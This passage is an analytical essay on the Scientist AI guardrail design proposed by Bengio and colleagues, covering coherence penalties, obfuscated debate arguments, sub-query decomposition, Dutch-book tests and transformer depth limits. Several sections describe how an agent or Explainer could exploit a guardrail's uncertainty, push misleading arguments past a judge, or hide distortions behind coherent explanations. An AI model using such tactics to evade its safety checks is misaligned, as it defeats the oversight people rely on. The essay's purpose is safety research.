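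But incoherence also allows reasoning to help. A proof sketch can correct a poor direct answer, just as working out 17 times 23 corrects a network's probability of 0.5 for "391 is prime". Prystawski and colleagues found that intermediate guesses can help too, if the network estimates each link more accurately than it estimates the final answer directly. Whether 0.80 or 0.30 improves on 0.5 depends on which row of the table has the more accurate estimates, and we can't tell that from the table.

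Training should reduce such disagreements, since the objective reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. As the direct answers improve, the Explainer adds less, and it helps mainly on questions where those answers are still inaccurate. The Predictor's other estimates may also be poor on those questions.

The Predictor's accuracy limits how far the Explainer can move an answer. Suppose every probability the Predictor gives is within $\delta$ of the posterior. An error in one statement's probability can shift the average by at most $\delta$, and an error in the final answer can shift it by at most another $\delta$, so with $m$ statements in a chain, the average is within $(m+1)\delta$ of the posterior. If $\delta$ is 0.02, the bound is 0.04 for one statement and 0.22 for ten. Errors often cancel, so the total error would typically be smaller, but an Explainer that favored misleading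 arguments would push it toward the bound.

The formal paper assumes that large errors become rare among the queries the system receives in use, which is weaker than assuming accuracy on every query. A generator could still make these errors common by steering toward them.

Bengio described a similar problem in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that a separately trained agent working against a guardrail would always find a way past it, because no guardrail is perfect. His solution is to train the two together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the places where the guardrail is uncertain. The same concern applies to the generator. The system may still work if the generator sometimes produces bad arguments, but perhaps not if it has learned which bad arguments are judged favorably.

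What the Explainer learns therefore depends on its training objective, which the formal paper doesn't specify. For components that choose outside tools, Bengio and colleagues would define success as a lower training loss rather than an effect on the world. Under the same rule, training would at least not reward the Explainer for seeking errors that favor a particular outcome.

The system could also report that its answer is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues treat "the posterior probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6" as a statement that is definitely true or false, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. The Predictor can also estimate the probability of this statement, and it should be unsure for the second patient. However, this estimate comes from the same network, so it may share the network's mistakes.

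### Arguments whose every step looks sound

Bengio and colleagues argue that if a rationale looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements will be inconsistent, and the training objective will penalize the inconsistency. They conclude that a chain of reasoning can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion without incurring this penalty.

The design handles some weak arguments well. Suppose ten independent statements together prove a conclusion, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true. A reasoning trace might include all ten and end with the conclusion as if it were certain. The Predictor assigns only a 35 percent probability to all ten being true. If the conclusion has a 50 percent chance of being true when at least one statement is false, the averaged answer is 67 percent.

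A harder case comes from research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the false step.

Suppose 100 statements together imply that a drug is safe, and exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which. A probability of 0.99 is then correct for each statement alone, although the probability that all are true is zero. A Predictor that gave 0.99 at every step of the chain would put the probability that all are true at $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

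To get the right result, the Predictor would have to lower its estimates as the chain continued without a false statement. The correct probabilities are 99/100 for the first step, 98/99 for the second, and so on down to 1/2 for the ninety-ninth and 0 for the last. At the fiftieth step, the correct probability is still 0.98, so the Predictor is off by only 0.01.

Now suppose the Predictor's direct probability that the drug is safe is 0.05. The statements together imply safety, so the probability that they are all true can't exceed 0.05, and the 0.37 is inconsistent with the direct estimate. Bengio and colleagues are therefore right that such an argument would incur a penalty if it came up in training.

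But the penalty doesn't identify the mistake. Training could remove the inconsistency by lowering the probability of each statement from 0.99 to 0.97, since $0.97^{100}$ is just under 0.05. This would make the Predictor slightly less accurate about the 99 true statements without identifying the false one. Training could also raise the direct answer of 0.05, which would make things worse. Training can only correct arguments like those it has sampled, and the network no longer changes when a new one appears in use.

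Fornasiere and colleagues cite work on this problem, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras. In that method, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion much. The argument about the drug is unstable, because lowering each step's probability by 0.02 reduces the probability that all the steps hold from 0.37 to 0.05. The Scientist AI has no opposing debater, and the formal paper doesn't require the AI's arguments to be stable, though software could test their stability by varying the estimates slightly.

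The system could also compare the averaged answer with the direct one and decline to respond when they differ widely. This fits the formal paper's advice to abstain when uncertainty is large, and in *Latent Coherence*, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate. But a correct proof that moved an answer from 0.5 to 0.99 would also produce a large gap, so a rule strict enough to stop obfuscated arguments might block some of the most useful reasoning.

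The formal paper's safety theorem covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it would not cover a single case in which a misleading argument succeeded. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. They suppose that severe harm to 100 users would require 100 false safety judgments about each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 percent of possible Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all.

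They call the figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The Explainer is a reason to doubt independence, because an argument that made one harmful message look safe might work for thousands of similar messages, and the same Explainer could propose it each time.

### Accuracy in the limit, and beliefs without words

Most of the formal paper's accuracy claims, including one about overconfidence, apply as data and computation increase without limit. In that claim, for a chosen margin $\rho$, the Predictor fails on a query if its answer is within $\rho/2$ of certainty while the posterior is more than $\rho$ from it. With $\rho = 0.3$, the Predictor would fail if it reported 0.89 when the posterior was 0.62.

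Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the queries it receives, and the result follows in a few lines. Because the proof assumes this convergence, it can't show how much computation a reliable guardrail would need, or how often one of realistic size would be overconfident. They leave measuring the error from limited computation to future work.

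Another gap is that the system may have knowledge it can't express. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a network to report what it represents as true when its training data mostly show what people would say. Bengio claimed only a partial solution in his 2025 talk. He argued that, with enough data and computation, the system might fail to report something it knows but would not confidently assert a falsehood. He told 80,000 Hours that the network could still contain beliefs that don't correspond to anything in natural language.

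These beliefs could still affect the answers. Suppose the network has learned from thousands of cases that a certain pattern in blood test results suggests a drug reaction, but no sentence describes the pattern. The Explainer can't propose it, but the Predictor can still use it when judging the cause of the rash, because it receives the full notes as well as the proposed statements. This might improve the answer, but the explanation would be incomplete.

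This weakens a claim by Fornasiere and colleagues, who describe the design as a bottleneck that forces predictions through a causal model people can inspect. That would be true if the final judgment depended only on the statements. A system could enforce this, for example by giving the Predictor only the skin test result in the last step, but it would then lose any useful information that the statements left out.

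Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden process in the network's weights could produce generally coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that distortions would have to be coordinated to be dangerous, that few networks would have such coordination by chance, and that training does not reward it.

### Planned experiments

The formal paper reports no experiments. In its July 2026 announcement, LawZero called the paper a formal case resting on assumptions and said the team was proposing tests of them. The paper suggests inspecting the Explainer's statements, checking whether the Predictor distinguishes a claim from a report that someone made it, and checking whether rewording or translating a question changes the answer.

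Before the paper appeared, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also fine-tune a larger existing model, which would be cheaper and produce a more capable system but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Either way, the aim would be to show improved honesty without a loss of ability.

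He mentioned an early finding that a little fine-tuning of any kind lowered the benchmark scores of most open models the team had tried. He suspected that developers had fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after Scientist AI training wouldn't necessarily mean the model had become less capable.

Bengio expects the structured reasoning to make the system more capable than current models. He argued that an ordinary chain of thought can contain convincing nonsense, because its argument doesn't have to break down into parts as a mathematical proof does. Wiblin was skeptical, since AI companies would presumably invest more in the method if it worked better. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

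Researchers would need to test whether the Explainer helps separately from testing honesty and ability. They could take questions with known answers, give the same Predictor several different sets of statements for each, and compare the resulting averages with one another and with the direct answer. If the averages agreed more closely as training progressed and were more accurate than the direct answers on hard questions, the Explainer would be helping. Researchers could also repeat the test with an Explainer trained to mislead, to measure how much the Predictor's neutrality protects against misleading statements.

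## Replacing the trace with separate questions

A predictor can also get intermediate steps from several short questions instead of one long text. Each sub-query goes into a fresh context that contains the patient's notes but nothing the model wrote earlier, and ordinary software combines the answers by a fixed rule. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar averaging method, but their software draws truth values for the premises at random and builds later queries on the draws. If there are few enough premises, the software can query the predictor on every combination of truth values instead of drawing them at random.

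### One question in three parts

Suppose the patient's doctor wants to know whether she would get another rash if she took the antibiotic again. That depends mostly on whether the drug caused the first one. The software sends the predictor three queries, each with the same notes:

1. Did the antibiotic cause the first rash? The predictor returns 0.62.
2. Suppose it did. Would she get a rash if she took it again? The predictor returns 0.80.
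3. Suppose it did not. Would she get a rash if she took it again? The predictor returns 0.05.

The software then applies the law of total probability:

$$0.62 \times 0.80 + 0.38 \times 0.05 \approx 0.52.$$

A language model reasoning in a single trace might write that the drug caused the first rash and then answer 0.80. Here the software sends the second and third queries regardless of the first answer, so nothing the network outputs enters any context. Asking again gives the same result, and there is no growing text in which a speaker could emerge. However, the procedure can't correct a bad answer to any of the three queries, so if the predictor is wrong about the first rash, the final figure will be wrong too.

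### Premises that stand or fall together

Asking about each premise separately and multiplying the answers can give a very inaccurate joint probability. Suppose two patients took capsules from the same batch, and there is an even chance that the factory contaminated the whole batch. The predictor gives each patient's capsule a 0.5 probability of being contaminated, and multiplying gives 0.25 that both were. But either both capsules were contaminated or neither was, so the right answer is 0.5. With ten patients, the product is about 0.001 and the right answer is still 0.5.

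Neither of the predictor's answers was wrong, but two separate probabilities $p$ and $q$ don't determine the probability that both statements are true. That probability can lie anywhere between $\max(0, p + q - 1)$ and $\min(p, q)$, which for the capsules means between 0 and 0.5. A guardrail that multiplied together the separate failure probabilities of several safeguards could miss nearly all the risk that they fail together.

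A model writing a single trace would probably avoid this mistake, because its statement about the first capsule would be in its context when it judged the second. Using a fresh context for each question prevents an accidental early answer from influencing later ones, but it also removes the information that connects the premises.

The software can restore the connection by asking about the second capsule twice, once on the assumption that the first was contaminated and once on the assumption that it wasn't. The predictor returns 1 and 0, which gives four branches:

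| Branch | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both capsules contaminated | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Only the first | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Only the second | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

If the doctor wants to know something else, such as whether the ward needs to order more of an antidote, the software asks that question in every branch and averages the answers, weighted by these probabilities. This average has none of the sampling noise that made a report from a single chain so inaccurate.

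### The number of branches

With $k$ yes-or-no premises there are $2^k$ branches, and the final question takes one query in each. Working out the branch probabilities takes another $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1$ queries, so the total is $2^{k+1} - 1$. That is 2,047 queries for ten premises and, as with the Explainer's statements, about 2 million for twenty. A hospital might pay for two thousand short queries before an important decision, but it would be unlikely to pay for two million.

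The software needs far fewer queries if most premises don't affect each other directly. In a chain where each premise depends only on the one before it and the final answer depends only on the last, the total is $2k + 1$, or 41 queries for twenty premises. More generally, if each premise depends directly on at most $d$ others, the premises need at most $k \cdot 2^d$ queries. To keep the total small, the final question must also depend directly on only a few premises. The software still has to add up the branches, but it can often do so in stages, summing over a premise as soon as nothing later depends on it. This arithmetic takes far less computation than running the network.

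Asking about a common cause can account for the dependence between answers with fewer queries. For ten patients, asking about each capsule under every combination of answers about the earlier ones takes 1,023 queries. If the software first asks whether the batch was contaminated, then asks about each capsule under both answers, it needs 21. *ANCHOR* (2026) automates this by having a language model group the factors in a decision under shared hidden variables and then estimate the conditional probabilities. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), researchers supplied the structure of real Bayesian networks and had language models fill in the probabilities. Combining these estimates with data worked better than data alone, even with many data points.

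These savings depend on a correct structure. If the structure leaves out the connection between the two capsules, it treats them as independent and the answer is again 0.25.

The software can also skip improbable branches. Suppose each of twenty premises independently has a 95 percent chance of being true. Of the roughly one million branches, the 1,351 with at most three false premises have a total probability of 98.4 percent. Skipping the rest can change the answer by at most 1.6 percentage points. A guardrail could count every skipped branch as harmful, so that skipping never made an action look safer than it was.

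### Who writes the sub-queries

Someone has to decide which premises to ask about. People could write one list for all cases of a kind, a model could write a list for each case before it sees any answers, or a model could choose each question after seeing the answers so far.

| Plan | What can influence later questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list written by people | Nothing from this case | Misses whatever is unusual about the case |
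| List a model writes in advance | The notes and the earlier items on the list | May leave out the questions that matter most |
| Adaptive list | The notes, earlier questions and earlier answers | Can steer toward a conclusion |

Doctors already use fixed checklists for suspected drug reactions. A system that takes its questions from such a list has no self-conditioning loop. If a model writes the list in advance, the model still conditions on its own text, but only in choosing topics. As with the Explainer's statements, this affects the final answer only if the predictor is incoherent.

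A plan that adapts to earlier answers brings back a narrower form of the loop. Suppose the right answer is 0.62, but the predictor is incoherent, so each way of breaking up the question is equally likely to return 0.75 or 0.49. The planning model accepts an answer of 0.75, but after 0.49 it tries one more breakdown and reports that result instead. It therefore reports 0.75 three-quarters of the time, and its answers average 0.685. Every number came from a fresh context, and the bias came entirely from letting the first answer determine whether to stop. If the software always used two breakdowns and averaged their results, its answers would average 0.62.

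Unlike an adaptive plan, a list of questions written in advance can't follow up on something unexpected, so its quality matters. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast 59 basketball games nine times each. They defined a crux as a factual question on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. The same model read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts and listed in advance the cruxes it expected. The researchers pooled the expected and actual cruxes and grouped those with the same meaning. Only 13.4 percent of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2 percent when the "expected" and "actual" labels were shuffled at random.

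On 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 percent, but in that test the model that wrote the list hadn't seen the web searches behind the forecasts. Asking for more specific questions on the basketball games narrowed the gap by about a third. Cruxes taken from a single forecast of each game came much closer to the shuffled figure, but still missed many of the cruxes found by comparing all nine forecasts.

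Where repeated forecasts disagree, a single trace could have gone either way, so the software most needs to branch on those premises. A list written in advance apparently misses many of them. However, Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so some of the missed ones may hardly affect the forecast. Most of the models they tested were also small, and their method can't find a question that every forecast gets wrong in the same way.

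Their results suggest that a system could instead write many traces, extract the points of disagreement (cruxes), discard the traces, and put each crux to the predictor as a sub-query. The free text would then affect which questions the system asked but not the answers. But comparing nine forecasts of a game produced about 28 distinct cruxes, with no sign that the number was leveling off. Without a sparse structure, 28 true-or-false cruxes produce 268 million branches. The Metaculus events had only about five cruxes each.

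*CruxBench* (2026) measures the value of an intermediate question by how far its eventual answer moves a prediction market. Across 293 forecasting questions, weaker models did no better than a random baseline, while questions from models with higher scores generally improved forecasts. According to Reber and colleagues, the strongest model scored only 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the question's resolution time at random. Unrelated news can also move a market, so these scores are noisy.

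### Experiments with sub-questions

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how a model performs when it answers each sub-question in a separate context. They gave 1,200 questions from four collections to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asked in one context when The Shins formed and in another when Paramore did. It could revise the remaining sub-questions as the answers came in. Finally, it received the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers.

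The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single context. They then inserted mistakes into the reasoning and, in a separate test, had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
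| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points, although the model still did slightly better than the 79.7 percent it scored when it answered directly after seeing worked examples. Sometimes it wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and repeated it.

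Radhakrishnan and colleagues interpret the last two columns as evidence that the written reasoning was more faithful, meaning it better reflected how the model reached its answer, but the two columns have different causes. Most of the increase in answers changed by a mistake already appears when the sub-questions share one context, so it seems to come from the sub-question format. The protection against a wrong suggestion appears only with separate contexts. A sub-question about when a band formed doesn't contain the user's opinion, so the opinion can't affect its answer. The suggestion could still influence how the model chose sub-questions and combined their answers, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

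For a predictor, making the final answer depend more on the sub-answers isn't always good, because a wrong sub-answer is then more likely to make the final answer wrong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model passed on its sub-answers as plain statements, so a guess and a known fact looked the same. It also chose its sub-questions adaptively and combined the answers itself. Their experiment therefore supports using separate contexts but doesn't test the full procedure, which weights the branches and combines them by a fixed rule.

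*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test that measured probabilities. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast with all of this in its context. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them. The version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4 percent of resamples of the questions, so the difference could still be due to chance.

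Only one of the score's two parts improved. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, so the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies better. But the forecasts got worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and that measure fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions therefore seem to have helped only with calibration. They also came with extra research, most of it done two days later, and a model combined everything in one context. Some or all of the improvement may have come from the additional information.

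### Methods that discard earlier reasoning

Other researchers let the model reason but discard most of the reasoning along the way. In *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Teng, Yu and colleagues (2025) have a model split a question into sub-questions and mark which ones depend on others. The model answers the independent ones, then writes a simpler question that includes those answers as known conditions. It repeats this process a set number of times, without seeing the earlier reasoning.

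With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the method averaged 80.8 percent across six sets of questions, compared with 73.7 percent for a chain of thought and 75.5 percent for a vote over five chains. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several articles. The score there rose from 67.2 to 80.6. On MMLU-CF, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gain over a chain of thought was only about a point.

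The new question includes the sub-answers but not their probabilities. In the hospital example, the first round would answer that the antibiotic caused the first rash. The new question would then be whether a patient would get another rash, given that the antibiotic caused the first, and the model would answer 0.80 instead of 0.52. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a poor first breakdown, which they call a frequent problem, and that the resulting errors may compound. The context is shorter, but the model still conditions on its own guesses as if they were facts.

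Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, cut long traces into chunks. After 8,000 tokens, the software clears the context and restarts the model with the question and the last 4,000 tokens of its reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason this way for up to 24,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, it did at least as well as the same model trained with its full history. It also kept improving when allowed far more than 24,000 tokens, while the model with its full history leveled off.

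The aim was to save computation. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on traces averaging 94,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 processor, compared with 27 months for the ordinary method. Their results also show that these models seldom need most of what they wrote earlier. Two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, lost little accuracy with chunks of 16,000 tokens, even without special training. Large crossword puzzles were an exception, because the model has to keep track of the words it has already filled in.

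This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a model kept a running total more accurately when it saw only its most recent turns. But deleting old text doesn't remove an early mistake if the model keeps copying it forward. A trace of 24,000 tokens crosses four chunk boundaries, and a mistaken claim with a 90 percent chance of surviving each one has a 66 percent chance of surviving all four. The software also keeps the first hundred tokens of the trace in every chunk, since they may contain a plan. This preserves the opening, the part most likely to cause lock-in. Aghajohari and colleagues didn't test whether their method helps a model recover from a bad start.

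### Answers that contradict each other

A predictor that sees only one sub-query at a time can't adjust its answer to fit the others. But the sub-queries all concern the same patient. As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, separate calls estimate quantities in a single probability distribution, so the usual rules of probability apply across them.

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.62 that the drug caused the rash, 0.30 that a virus did, and 0.80 that one or the other did. Only one of them can be the cause, so the first two answers should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.92. Someone betting at these odds could sell bets on the drug and the virus for a total of 0.92 and buy a bet on "one or the other" for 0.80. Each bet pays 1 if it wins, so the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 0.12 whatever the cause was. A set of bets that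 makes a profit in every case is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn this into a test that doesn't require the right answers. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses stakes $b_i$ that total at most one unit. The largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

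$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\; \max_i \big| (M\pi)_i - p_i \big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes. Standard software can calculate both sides. The right side is the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, measured by the largest change to any one answer. In the rash example, the bettor stakes a third of a unit on each event and makes 0.04. Changing each answer by 0.04, to 0.58, 0.26 and 0.84, makes them coherent.

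Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. They asked each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the Mistral model's answers coherent would therefore have required changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, though accuracy varied much less than coherence.

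Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, which is a concern here because the procedure's sub-queries are linked by design. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, so the software should use identical wording in every branch and change only the assumption.

A model can pass simple checks and still fail others. In *Latent Coherence*, almost all the models gave probabilities that added up to 1 over the possible states, but several failed a test that compared a direct answer with an average over a hidden variable.

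### Reconciling the answers

The software can replace the predictor's answers with the nearest coherent set. If it measures distance by the sum of squared changes, this lowers the total squared error whatever the truth is. In the rash example, where the correct posteriors are 0.62, 0.30 and 0.92, the total squared error falls from 0.0144 to 0.0096. But two of the three answers were already right, and the correction makes both worse, because incoherence shows that something is wrong but not which answer to change.

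When the direct answer and the one combined from sub-queries disagree, the software also has to choose between them, and the combined answer isn't always better. *Latent Coherence* examined cases where the gap was large, more than about 12 percentage points near an even chance. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combined answer was closer to the truth in 64 percent of these cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. DeepSeek's mistakes were mostly in its probabilities for the hidden premise rather than in its answers under each assumption. With only 16 to 32 such cases per model, these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that developers should test both methods on questions with known answers before programming the software to use either one.

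## Answering with no written reasoning: what it avoids and what it costs

The network answers every sub-query in a single run. The simplest predictor would run the network once on the doctor's original question and report the result. This removes the loop, but also the extra computation that a written trace provides.

### What a single pass avoids

When the network answers in a single run, it samples nothing, so none of its own samples can enter its input. The same notes always give the same probability. With no written reasoning, an unlucky opening about viruses can't lower that probability from 0.62 to 0.12. A simulated consultant has no sentences of his own to build on, although the notes may still quote a real consultant.

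A wrong framing can still form inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to these numbers, so later layers build on what earlier ones computed. An early layer might encode that the notes mention no fever, and later layers might rule out a virus on that basis. The network would then make the same mistake as the six-sentence trace, but the doctor would have no sentence to question. Probes like those that found answers before the trace might detect the mistake, but only if researchers knew what to look for.

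This kind of lock-in is probably milder than the written kind. A layer can pass on a weight of 0.30 for the virus as a number, whereas a trace has to put it into words and often drops it. The error is also the same on every run, so a test on known cases would expose it. Ordinary training uses the error in the final answer to adjust all the layers together, which it can't do as directly through a randomly drawn word.

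### The amortization gap

Single-pass answers have a different source of error. A network trained by amortized inference approximates the result of Bayes' rule, and the difference between its output and the correct result is called the amortization gap.

Prior-data fitted networks, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021, are a simple example. Suppose we want to predict whether the next patient on a new drug will get a rash, and every rash rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The training software draws a rate at random, simulates a group of patients with that rate, and hides the last patient's outcome. The network receives the other outcomes and gives a probability for the hidden one. The software scores this probability by log loss, adjusts the network, and repeats the process with a new rate.

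Let $D$ be the visible outcomes, $y$ the hidden one, $P$ the correct posterior probabilities and $Q$ the network's. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln Q(y \mid D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[H\big(P(\cdot \mid D)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid D)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid D)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the correct prediction, which the network can't change. The second term measures the amortization gap. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the network's, and it is zero only when the two agree on every dataset that training can produce. Lowering the loss therefore moves the network's predictions toward those given by Bayes' rule, although nobody computes a posterior.

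In this example, the correct answer after $k$ rashes among $n$ patients is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so three rashes among ten patients give 0.33. If the simulated groups never had more than 18 visible patients, the lowest correct answer in training was $1/20$, or 0.05. For five rashes among 1,000 patients, the correct answer is 0.006, but the network was never trained to return anything that low and might return 0.05.

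A low average loss can hide errors that matter to a guardrail. If the posterior risk of some action is 1 percent and the network returns 0.1 percent, its expected loss on that query rises by only 0.014 nats. If one query in a thousand has an error this large, the average loss rises by 0.000014 nats, which developers would hardly notice.

The gap can come from too little training or too small a network, and developers can address both. It can also arise because the correct answer requires more consecutive steps than the network can perform in one run, in which case more training at the same depth wouldn't help.

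### How many steps fit in one run

Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another. A network with 80 layers therefore performs 80 rounds of computation per run, and a longer input adds work to each round without adding rounds. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each new token starts another run that can use the results of earlier runs.

Complexity theorists model such computations as circuits made of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. In these circuits, a gate can read any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place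 transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied both a problem that can be solved in parallel and one that is inherently serial. Modular addition is the easier, parallel one. If a nurse postpones a test by three days, then five, then six, the final weekday depends only on the total delay, so the network can process all the delays in parallel.

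Researchers widely conjecture that composing permutations of five objects lies outside TC⁰. An example is working out where five patients in five beds end up after a list of instructions, each of which moves some or all of them to different beds. The order of the instructions matters, so adding them up doesn't work. A shallow method exists for four beds or fewer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of length $n$.

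| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the five beds |
| Up to a power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

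A short trace adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for networks that compute with a fixed number of digits. They also proved that $T$ written steps let such a network solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) gives solving systems of linear equations as another hard problem. For any fixed number of layers, some systems are too large for a transformer to solve directly, even if its width grows as a power of the number of unknowns. But a transformer with four layers and a fixed width can solve a system of any size by writing out the solution step by step.

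These theorems depend on their assumptions. Most of the negative results rely on unproven conjectures that certain classes of problem differ. The positive results show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's also assume idealized attention and a slightly modified architecture. Changing the assumptions can even change which problems a transformer can solve. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a proof that transformers can't determine whether a list contains an odd number of ones, and presents this as a limit at any scale. But the original proof concerns a simplified kind of attention that reads only the highest-scoring position, and Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough for this task in practice.

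The limits also apply to inputs of unlimited length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines how long a problem a network of fixed depth can handle. A network can follow 128 bed instructions in seven rounds instead of 128 by merging neighboring instructions into 64 combined ones, merging those into 32, and continuing until one is left. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that every four extra layers double the number of steps the network can handle, so 32 layers are enough for any problem of this kind with up to 107 steps, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000.

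The formal definition of the Scientist AI's Predictor allows only queries of bounded length. Theory therefore doesn't rule out a network deep enough to answer all of them in a single pass, though training might not find one.

### What trained networks do without a trace

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a version of the bed problem with 60 possible arrangements, so guessing is right 1.7 percent of the time. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after every instruction were always right, for up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced this writing with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5 to 1.9 percent.

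They also trained networks to answer without writing a trace, using the correct arrangement after each instruction as a training signal. As the theory predicts, deeper networks could follow more instructions. A network with two layers could follow about 8, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

Training didn't always find a shallow method where one exists. On a related problem that a single pass can solve in principle, networks that wrote no reasoning reached only 25 percent accuracy. Networks that wrote down only some of the intermediate arrangements, at regular intervals, did no better than guessing. With the right training, a four-layer network can follow about 30 instructions in a single pass, so at least some of the gaps between written arrangements must have been short enough for the network's depth.

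A predictor that can't work out where the patients end up could still be well calibrated if it gave each of the 60 arrangements a probability of 1/60, because each would be right as often as predicted. But the instructions determine the true arrangement, so the posterior gives it a probability of 1 and has a log loss of 0, while the predictor's answer has a log loss of 4.1 nats. LawZero's training objective would penalize this difference as an error, and further training couldn't remove the error if the list was too long for the network's depth.

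Large language models fall well short of these theoretical limits when they answer directly. He, Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same problem in words. With a trace, the largest model was right 62 percent of the time after four instructions and 29 percent after eight. Without one, no model was right more than 3 percent of the time at any length. A network with dozens of layers should have enough depth for four instructions, and the models did just as badly on variants that have shallow solutions. Their training had apparently not taught them to do these tasks in one pass.

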